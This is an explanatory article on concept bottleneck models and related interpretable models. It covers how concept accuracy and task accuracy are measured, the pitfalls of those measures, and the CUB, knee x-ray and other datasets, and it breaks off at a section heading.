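# Measuring concept accuracy and task accuracy in concept-based interpretable models

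## What are concept-based models, and which two accuracies are measured?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that computes its answer from properties a person can name. For example, to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint gradually wears down, a radiologist checks the x-ray for a few signs, mainly bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from the pixels, so the radiologist can't check whether it detected a spur. A concept-based model first predicts the signs and then computes the grade from those predictions. The radiologist can read the predicted signs and change one to see how it affects the grade.

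These properties, such as "bone spur" for a knee or "red wing" for a bird, are the model's concepts. Systems for recognising faces and animals were already making predictions from concepts in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks later overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this approach with modern networks, and the field has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

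A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two halves. The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$, such as an x-ray, into $k$ numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor $f$ turns those $k$ numbers into the final prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Hats mark predictions, while plain $c$ and $y$ are the true concept values and label. The label predictor $f$ receives only $\hat{c}$ as input, hence the word "bottleneck". The encoder is usually a deep network, and the label predictor is usually much smaller. In the bird-identification model of Koh and colleagues, $f$ is a single linear layer, so each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of each species.

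Task accuracy is how well $f(g(x))$ predicts $y$. Concept accuracy is how well $g(x)$ predicts $c$, usually averaged over the concepts. Researchers compute both on examples not used in training. Suppose a model judges ten yes-or-no signs on each of ten x-rays, then grades each x-ray. If it gets 93 of the 100 signs and 7 of the 10 grades right, its concept accuracy is 93% and its task accuracy is 70%. The word "accuracy" also covers measures of error. Koh and colleagues treat knee grades and knee signs as numbers and report the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of an error, where lower is better.

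Either accuracy can be high while the other is low. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained several CBM variants on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts. Three variants that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor got 98% of the concepts right but only 9% to 10% of the classes, while a comparable network with no concept constraint got 77% of the classes right. The dataset has 40 part concepts for 158 classes, and detecting a part that many classes share does little to identify the class. They found the reverse on photographs of birds, where a variant named MCBM had the highest task accuracy of the six CBMs (74%) but the lowest concept accuracy (72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the others).

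Those wrong predictions matter because a CBM's predicted concepts are its explanation. A radiologist who reads or corrects the entry "bone spur: present" needs the predicted value behind it to correspond to actual bone spurs. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy to estimate this alignment between $\hat{c}$ and $c$, but they caution that a model relying on accidental correlations can still score well on a skewed set of examples.

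### The two founding datasets

Computing concept accuracy requires concept labels, which very few real-world datasets include, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. Koh and colleagues used two datasets that have them.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset holds 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one point in time. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. *The effect of interactions between BMI and sustained depressive symptoms* describes grade 0 as a knee with no visible change, grade 2 as one with definite bone spurs, and grade 4 as one with large spurs, a markedly narrowed joint space, severe sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and deformed bone ends. Because these signs define the grade, the task suits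 a CBM unusually well. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), which presents a newer grader that uses the same signs, shows how much grading can depend on them. When the grader was denied the joint-space evidence, the share of grade-4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to zero.

Radiologists had assessed 18 signs, but they assessed most of these only in participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some point. Everyone else was given a zero for those signs. The signs therefore cannot separate most grade-0 knees from grade-1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades before using the data, which left four levels from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight signs, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and too rare to learn. The ten remaining concepts are bone spurs and sclerosis at four sites each, and joint-space narrowing on the two sides of the knee.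 They are ordinal, meaning that their values are ordered steps of severity. The labels are instance-level, meaning that each x-ray has its own, and two knees of the same grade can show different signs.

The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 312 yes-or-no attributes for every image, describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers who were not birding experts supplied the annotations, one worker for each, and they did not always agree on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous.

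Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings for more than half of the crows in the data, every crow is labelled as having black wings. The researchers then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. These CUB concept labels are class-level, meaning that all photographs of a species share the same labels, even those in which the wing is hidden. A network that recognised the species could therefore predict all 112 concepts correctly without detecting the wings.

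### Training the two halves

Koh and colleagues set out the three standard ways to fit $g$ and $f$ to training examples $(x, c, y)$. The label loss $L_Y$ is a number that grows as the predicted label moves away from the true one, and $L_{C_j}$ is the same kind of loss for concept $j$. The index $i$ runs over training examples, and "arg min" means the function that makes the sum smallest.

Independent training fits each half separately, on true values:

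$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from true concepts, but at test time it receives predicted ones, with errors that never occurred in its training data. Sequential training removes the mismatch. It fits $g$ as before and then fits $f$ to the encoder's actual output:

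$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

If the encoder habitually underrates bone spurs, $f$ can now learn to compensate. Joint training goes further and fits both halves at once, on a combined loss:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Errors on the label now change the encoder $g$ too, so the predicted concepts can shift towards whatever improves the final answer. The weight $\lambda$ limits this shift. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the concept term vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network. Its middle layer still has $k$ units, but none of them is trained to represent a concept such as bone spurs. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the concept loss alone determines $g$, and $f$ is trained on $g$'s output, as in sequential training.

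Koh and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on validation data. This was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task. The two values are not comparable, because one weights squared errors on ten concepts and the other weights classification losses on 112. For the knee task, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 was too low. The predicted concepts were so far from the true ones that replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

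Their results on held-out data, all of them errors, were as follows.

| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |

On the bird data, joint training reduced species errors by about a sixth but barely changed the average concept error, so that average barely reflects whatever change in the encoder's output helped $f$. On the knee data, joint training predicted the grade no better than sequential training did. It predicted the concepts slightly worse, by a margin about as large as the spread between training runs.

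Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both widely used. Independent training suits users who want to correct concepts by hand, but training both halves of the model this way can require true concept labels, which are often hard to get.

### What passes through the bottleneck

For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes an unbounded score called a logit, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A soft CBM passes the probability or the logit directly to the label predictor, while a hard CBM passes only 0s and 1s. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) obtains these values by applying a cut-off to each probability or, where concepts exclude one another, by setting the most likely concept to 1 and the rest to 0. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo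 and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead averages the label predictor's output over the possible combinations of 0s and 1s, weighting each by its probability.

A soft CBM keeps the difference between probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, while a hard CBM rounds both to 1. The extra detail tends to improve task accuracy. According to Havasi and colleagues, the most predictive CBMs use soft concepts, and Knab and colleagues find real-valued concepts in most published models. But the extra detail can also include information about the label that the true concept values do not contain, a problem known as leakage.

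Koh and colleagues' joint bird model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs when $f$ received logits and 22.4% when it received probabilities. They suspect that squashing logits into probabilities makes the model harder to train.

One number per concept is a narrow channel, particularly when the annotated concepts leave out much of what the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened it. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept $i$: $v_i^+$ for the case where the concept is present and $v_i^-$ for the case where it is absent. A small scoring function takes both vectors and outputs $\hat{p}_i$, the probability that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

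$$v_i = \hat{p}_i\, v_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, v_i^-$$

At $\hat{p}_i = 0.1$, the mixture is one tenth the "present" vector and nine tenths the "absent" vector. The label predictor $f$ receives all the mixtures concatenated, so with 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, for example, its input is 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a plain CBM. Training is joint, and a weight $\alpha$ on the concept loss serves the same purpose as $\lambda$. Concept accuracy for a CEM is measured on the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$, but $f$ uses the vectors, which can carry much more information.

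*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) presents the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which learns its own concepts without concept labels and combines them using weights that vary with the input. Because there are no annotated concepts to compare against, a SENN has no concept accuracy in the sense defined above.

### Entropy, mutual information and ROC-AUC

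Tests that go beyond the two accuracies often use information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before it is known. For a label $y$, the entropy in bits is $H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. If a bird is equally likely to be a crow or a gull, the entropy of its species is 1 bit. With 200 equally likely species it is about 7.6 bits, and with only one possible species it is 0. The conditional entropy $H(y \mid c)$ is the average uncertainty about $y$ that remains once the concepts $c$ are known.

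Mutual information is the difference between the two, $I(y; c) = H(y) - H(y \mid c)$, or how much knowing $c$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. If every crow in the example has dark wings and every gull pale ones, wing colour and species share 1 bit of mutual information; if dark wings are equally common in both, they share none. The quantity also has a conditional form, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo use to measure leakage:

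$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

This is how much the soft predictions $\hat{c}$ reduce uncertainty about the label once the hard concepts $c$ are known. It is zero if the soft predictions add no information about the label beyond what the hard concepts give.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates a yes-or-no classifier by its scores, without fixing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of positives detected against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two knees with a bone spur score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (all but 0.4 against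 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

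## How is concept accuracy computed, and what counts as a high score?

For yes-or-no concepts, concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match their labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, count a concept as present when its probability is at least 0.5. With $N$ test inputs and $k$ concepts, the formula is

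$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{c}_j^{(i)} = c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the prediction after the cut-off, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Koh and colleagues report concept error, which is one minus the accuracy, so the 3.4% error of their independent and sequential bird models corresponds to an accuracy of 96.6%.

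A concept accuracy score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Furby and colleagues measured 99.9% on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts are the 52 cards of the pack, and 75% on CheXpert, a set of real chest x-rays with concepts such as "fracture". But a model that marked every card as absent from every picture would still score 94% on the playing cards, because it would be right on 49 of the 52 concepts each time.

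### Metrics for graded and rare concepts

Graded concepts, such as the severity of a bone spur, call for a measure of distance. Koh and colleagues use the root mean squared error, averaged over the ten knee concepts. For concept $j$ it is

$$\text{RMSE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{c}_j^{(i)} - c_j^{(i)}\big)^2}$$

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) instead reports mean squared error, which omits the square root, and mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors and so gives large errors less weight.

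Before training, Koh and colleagues rescaled each knee concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An encoder that predicted the average severity for every knee would therefore have an RMSE of about 1. Their CBMs had RMSEs of 0.53 to 0.54, which leaves a little under 30% of the concept variance unexplained (0.53² is about 0.28).

For yes-or-no concepts that are usually absent, F1 is more informative than accuracy. It combines precision, the share of "present" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of present concepts that the model detects. If $TP$ counts the correct "present" predictions, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses, then

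$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Correct "absent" predictions do not appear in the formula, so a large number of easy negatives cannot raise F1.

For $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the formula for ROC-AUC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s_p > s_q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_p = s_q)\Big]$$

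The index $p$ runs over the positives, $q$ over the negatives, and $s$ is the model's score.

### The always-absent baseline

If 200 of 1,000 bird concept labels are positive, a model that always predicts "absent" is right 800 times, so its accuracy is 80%. It never detects a present concept, so its F1 is 0. Its scores are all equal, so every comparison between a positive and a negative is a tie and its AUC is 0.5.

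One in five is close to the true rate for CUB, although Koh and colleagues seem to state a different one. They describe the imbalance between positive and negative labels as about 1:9 on average, which would make a tenth of the labels positive. Their results imply more. An error of 0.034 and an F1 of 0.92 fit together only if correct "present" predictions make up about 0.196 of all labels, since $2 \times 0.196 / (2 \times 0.196 + 0.034) = 0.92$. The missed positives come on top of these and cannot exceed 0.034, so between 20% and 23% of the labels are positive. (This treats averages over concepts as if they came from one pool of labels, so it is approximate.)

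Both figures can be right, because 1:9 is the average of the individual concepts' positive-to-negative ratios. For example, if one concept is present in 17 of 51 photographs and another is present in 3, their ratios are 1:2 and 1:16. These average 1:9, even though 20 of the 102 labels are positive.

The baseline helps interpret Koh and colleagues' comparison of CBMs with an ordinary network. They trained the network on species or knee grades alone, then fitted a linear probe to it, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. On the birds, the probe had a concept error of 9.3% and an F1 of 0.77, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% and 0.92 for the CBMs. On the knees, the best probe had an RMSE of 0.68, and the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the CBMs.

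A model with 91% concept accuracy gets about three times as many labels wrong as one with 97%. The table below shows counts per 1,000 labels that reproduce the published errors and F1 scores for the bird data, assuming 200 of the labels are positive.

| Bird concepts | Correct "present" | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 200 | 80.0% | 0 |
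| Linear probe | 156 | 49 | 44 | 90.7% | 0.77 |
| CBM | 183 | 17 | 17 | 96.6% | 0.92 |

On these counts the probe misses more than a fifth of the features that are present, and the CBM misses fewer than a tenth.

F1 and AUC also depend on how a researcher averages them across concepts. The researcher can compute them for each concept and take the mean, or pool the labels of all concepts first. Suppose a model ignores the 51 photographs and gives each of the two concepts its overall frequency as a score. Within each concept, every photograph gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. In the pooled data, the more common concept always gets the higher score, which raises the AUC to 0.72.

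### What the average hides

One badly predicted concept barely changes a mean over 112 concepts. If an encoder were perfect on 111 of them and had 50% accuracy on the last, no better than a coin toss, its concept accuracy would still be 99.6%, but a user could not rely on its predictions for that last concept.

The mean also hides how errors fall across images. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, illustrate this with a task that depends on two concepts, each predicted with 90% accuracy. If both errors always fall on the same images, 10% of images have a wrong concept. If they never coincide, 20% do, and a label predictor that needs both concepts can't be right on more than 80% of images. The mean is 90% either way. They therefore propose a "misprediction overlap" score, the share of images with at least $m$ wrong concepts:

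$$\text{MPO}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{c}_j^{(i)} \neq c_j^{(i)}\big) \geq m\Big)$$

In tests by its own developers, CME extracted concepts from an ordinary bird classifier with an average F1 of 86%, but a quarter of the test images had at least four wrong concepts.

The strictest version is exact match, the share of inputs with every concept right, which equals $1 - \text{MPO}(1)$:

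$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{c}^{(i)} = c^{(i)}\big)$$

If errors were independent and equally likely for all concepts, a model with 96.6% accuracy on 112 concepts would get every concept in an image right with probability $0.966^{112}$, or about 2%. If some concepts were harder than others, this probability would be even lower. Measured rates are much higher. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores for a standard CBM on CUB, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2, animal photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The fourth column below shows the rate that independent errors would give.

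| Dataset | Concepts | Mean concept accuracy | Exact match if independent | Measured exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 96.4% | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 97.9% | 16% | 80.3% |
| CelebA | 8 | 83.7% | 24% | 38.1% |

Errors cluster partly because the concepts are correlated. Different parts of a bird often share a colour, so an encoder that gets the breast colour wrong will often get the belly colour wrong too. Some concepts are mutually exclusive, so predicting a brown wing instead of a red one produces two errors. CUB's class-level labels also contribute, because an encoder that identifies the species can get all 112 concepts right, while one that confuses two species gets wrong every concept on which they differ.

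Xu and colleagues also built a model that scores how well a whole set of concepts fits together. It raised mean accuracy on CUB by less than a point, to 97.3%, but nearly doubled exact match, to 71.3%. The two scores can also be used to calculate the average number of errors in images with at least one error. This was about 6 for the standard CBM and about 10 for the new model, so the new model made errors on fewer images but made more of them in each. For the standard CBM, exact match also varied more than mean accuracy across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 0.2.

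A related measure is the probability that a model assigns to an image's complete set of true concept values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports the average negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better. On CUB, it was 16.5 for a soft CBM and 1.2 for a model that represents dependencies between concepts. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probabilities are about 1 in 14 million and 30%. The two models' mean concept accuracies were much closer, at 95.2% and 96.1%.

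Park also scored the probabilities one concept at a time. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between each probability and its 0-or-1 label, fell from 0.038 to 0.030. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities depart from observed frequencies, fell from 2.4% to 1.1%. These differences matter for soft CBMs, whose label predictors receive the probabilities themselves.

### Class-level and per-image labels

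A CUB score also depends on whether it uses the majority-vote class-level labels or the crowdworkers' original per-image (instance-level) ones. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets on the same 112 concepts. They counted the share of image-concept pairs on which the labels match:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big(c_j^{\text{image }i} = c_j^{\text{species of }i}\big)$$

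Agreement was about 82%. The crowdworkers had also rated their certainty from 1 to 4. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the pairs with the top certainty rating, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%, so uncertain annotations explain little of the mismatch.

Saralajew and colleagues give three causes. First, pose, obstruction or low resolution can hide a feature that the species normally has, such as its leg colour. Second, majority voting erases variation within a species, for example between males and females, because it labels a feature absent in all of the species' photographs when only a minority show it. Third, crowdworkers make mistakes. One marked body and tail concepts on a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

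In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the crowdworker marked the concept as present and the class-level label was "absent". Voting and annotator error can both produce this pattern, but a hidden feature normally leads the crowdworker to mark a concept as absent when the class-level label is "present". Hidden features still contribute to the disagreements, since agreement was lowest for the groups of concepts that are often out of sight, such as details of the tail.

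If a fifth of class-level labels are positive, as estimated, these figures imply that out of 100 image-concept pairs, about 14 are labeled positive in both sets, about 12 only by the crowdworker, and about 6 only by the class-level label. The F1 score between the two sets is therefore only about 0.6. Much of the 82% agreement comes from concepts labeled absent in both sets.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that voting improves overall performance but can harm fairness.

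With class-level labels, a model can also score well by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this shortcut can reach 100% concept accuracy. It can score well even if the model misidentifies some species. The ordinary bird classifier that Kazhdan and colleagues trained identified 82.7% of species correctly. With a lookup table added, it would get all 112 concepts right for those images. For the rest, the table would supply the concepts of the wrong species, but if a fifth of labels are positive, two species picked at random still agree on at least 68% of concepts. The overall concept accuracy would be at least $0.827 + 0.173 \times 0.68$, or about 94%. The species that a classifier confuses usually look alike, which would raise the figure. A concept accuracy of 95% on CUB is therefore no evidence that a model detects wings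 or beaks, and other tests are needed to find out which part of the image it relies on.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model following the visible evidence would match the class-level labels on only about 82% of pairs, so any score well above that must come from recognising the species. This argument assumes that the crowdworkers correctly marked what is visible, but some of their marks are wrong. A careful expert might match the class-level labels more often than they did, so 82% is better read as a rough guide than as a ceiling.

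Saralajew and colleagues also scored each model on the set of labels it had not trained on. A CEM trained on class-level labels scored 94.9% on those labels but 81.2% on the per-image ones. A CEM trained on per-image labels scored 79.8% on those and 84.1% on the class-level ones. They conclude that the two sets of labels are substantially consistent. The always-absent baseline weakens that conclusion, because it would score about 80% on the class-level labels and, by the rough count above, about 75% on the per-image ones.

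### When two metrics rank models in opposite orders

On the per-image labels, the model with the best accuracy may not have the best AUC. Saralajew and colleagues compared a CBM, a CEM and a constrained model of their own, which computes each concept score from a small patch of the photograph and is never trained on the species label.

| Model, trained and tested on per-image labels | Concept accuracy | ROC-AUC |
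|---|---|---|
| CBM | 80.2% | 0.640 |
| CEM | 79.8% | 0.666 |
| Constrained model | 74.8% | 0.702 |

Ranking the three models by AUC reverses their ranking by accuracy. The accuracy gap between the CBM and the CEM means little because it is no larger than the variation between training runs, but the constrained model differs clearly from both. Its accuracy is about what a model would get by always predicting "absent", yet its AUC is well above 0.5 and the highest of the three. Its scores therefore separate present from absent concepts better than the other models' scores do, but a cut-off of 0.5 discards much of that information.

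The better metric depends on the use. A radiologist who reads "bone spur: present" sees the result of a cut-off, so errors at that cut-off matter. AUC is better for a researcher who wants to know whether the encoder has learned the concept at all, because the cut-off can be moved afterwards. On the class-level labels, both metrics give the same ranking, with the CEM first, the CBM second and the constrained model third.

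### Adding noise to the labels on purpose

Crowdworkers' mistakes also affect training. To measure how much, Park, Mun and colleagues (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*) flipped each clean yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability and trained CBMs on the result. They used the same kind of encoder and linear label predictor as Koh and colleagues had used for birds.

| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
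|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the bird model still predicted 85% of concepts correctly but almost no species. A model that ignores the image and marks every concept absent would score about 80%, and the encoder had lost roughly two thirds of its lead over that baseline, which helps explain the collapse in species accuracy. Even 10% noise reduced species accuracy by 16.6 points.

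Park and colleagues also changed species labels at random, alone and together with the concept labels. Changing only the concept labels hurt performance almost as much as changing both. They suggest that the linear label predictor has too little capacity to fit wrong species labels closely.

Accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all susceptible, which helps to explain why such a modest fall in average concept accuracy could ruin the species predictions.

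Park and colleagues think the susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that noise pushes the encoder towards predicting "absent". Such an encoder would be right about nearly every feature a species lacks and wrong about most of the features the species has, which make up about the same share, 20% to 23%.

Small gains in mean concept accuracy can also accompany large gains in task accuracy. When Park and colleagues switched to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions robust to small changes in the weights, concept accuracy on the clean bird labels rose by 0.7 points and species accuracy rose by 4.7.

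The AwA2 results are also a reason not to compare concept accuracies across papers. With clean labels, Park and colleagues report 78.5% for a standard CBM on this dataset, while Xu and colleagues report 97.9%. Their task accuracies are only about four points apart, at 86.5% and 90.7%.

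## How much of the task can the concepts alone explain?

To judge a CBM's task accuracy, a researcher needs to compare it with the accuracy a perfect reasoner could reach from the true concept values alone. If two species have the same value for every concept, even a perfect reasoner has to guess between them.

Let $p(c, y)$ be the share of examples with concept vector $c$ and label $y$. A rule $f$ that receives only $c$ must give the same answer for every example with that vector, so it is right on a share $p(c, f(c))$ of all examples. It does best by choosing the most common label for each vector, which gives a ceiling:

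$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \sum_c p\big(c, f(c)\big) \;\leq\; \sum_c \max_y p(c, y)$$

Suppose a dataset has four equally common species and two concepts, "black wings" and "red breast". Crows and ravens have black wings but no red breast, gulls have neither, and robins have only the red breast. The best rule identifies every gull and robin and answers "crow" for every black-winged bird, so the ceiling is

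$$\max(0.25,\, 0.25) + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$$

If the concepts distinguish every species except crows and ravens, a model that predicts every concept correctly must still guess between those two. If each made up 25% of the data, the model's task accuracy could be at most 75%. If crows made up 40% and ravens 10%, the ceiling would be 90%, because a model that always guessed crow would be wrong only on the ravens. Adding the concept "dark plumage" would not help, since both species have it. Adding "wedge-shaped tail", which only the ravens have, would raise the ceiling to 100%.

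*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten equally common classes. The paper uses eight broad concepts, such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A classifier given the true concepts got 60% of the images right, which matches the formula if the ten classes have only six distinct concept vectors among them. Adding three concepts for the season a garment suits raised accuracy to 100%.

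In this dataset, all examples of a class have the same concept values, so 60% is the exact limit on accuracy for any rule that uses only the true values. A standard soft CBM with the original eight concepts got 91%, 31 points above this limit, while two hard CBMs got 52% and 58%. The soft CBM can exceed the limit only because its predicted probabilities carry extra information about the class.

### Sufficiency and completeness

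A ceiling below 100% does not always mean that concepts are missing, because the input itself may leave the label uncertain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore defines a complete concept set relative to the input. Once the concepts are known, the input should add almost no information about the label:

$$I(y; x \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid x, c) \approx 0$$

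In the example with four equally common species, half the birds have black wings, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each is a crow or a raven. Averaged over all the birds, the uncertainty $H(y \mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. If the species can always be identified from the photograph, $H(y \mid x, c)$ is 0, and the concepts are missing 0.5 bits of information about the species. If crows and ravens look identical in the photographs, $H(y \mid x, c)$ is also 0.5 bits, so the concepts are sufficient even though the highest possible accuracy is still 75%.

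Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. In an experiment on CUB, independently trained CBMs did worse than other soft CBMs when trained with fewer concepts, because their label predictors have less opportunity to use anything beyond the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that CBMs with automatically generated concepts tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This gap is weaker evidence of incompleteness, since errors in predicting the concepts could also cause it.

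Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so a common alternative is to compare accuracies. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for explaining a network that has already been trained:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{model}}$ is the network's accuracy, $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores. To compute $A_{\text{concepts}}$, Yeh and colleagues cut the network at an intermediate layer. They represent each concept as a direction in that layer's activations and score an input by how strongly its activations point in that direction, setting low scores to zero. They then train a small network to convert the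 concept scores back into activations, which they pass through the rest of the original network, left unchanged. A score of 1 means the concepts recover all of the network's accuracy above chance, and 0 means they recover none.

For example, Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. With chance at 50%, this corresponds to an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.4$, or about 89%, from the concepts alone.

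Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it doesn't always rise gradually as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with $m$ independent concepts, each present half the time, and a label that depends on whether the number present is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the label, so the completeness of those $m - 1$ concepts is 0. Adding the last one raises it to 1. To divide the completeness score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. Each concept in this example gets $1/m$.

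*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that learning the conversion back to activations can take a long time. For one yes-or-no concept and a classifier $h$ with outputs $-1$ and $+1$, it gives the main term of the score in closed form:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} \Pr(c = \ell)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c = \ell]\,\big|$$

This is the ceiling formula with the classifier's output in place of the true label. Suppose half of all reviews contain a concept, and the classifier calls 80% of these positive and 70% of the others negative. Counting positive as +1 and negative as −1, the average outputs for the two groups are 0.6 and −0.4, so the result is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.75$. Guessing the more common output in each group would also match the classifier 75% of the time.

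A high completeness score does not show that human-readable concepts are enough for the task. Yeh and colleagues' method chooses directions as concepts partly to maximise completeness, and the concept scores are continuous values from the network. The ceiling for a CBM is based on the true values of concepts that people have named, and these values generally carry less information.

### The 37.5% reference for CUB

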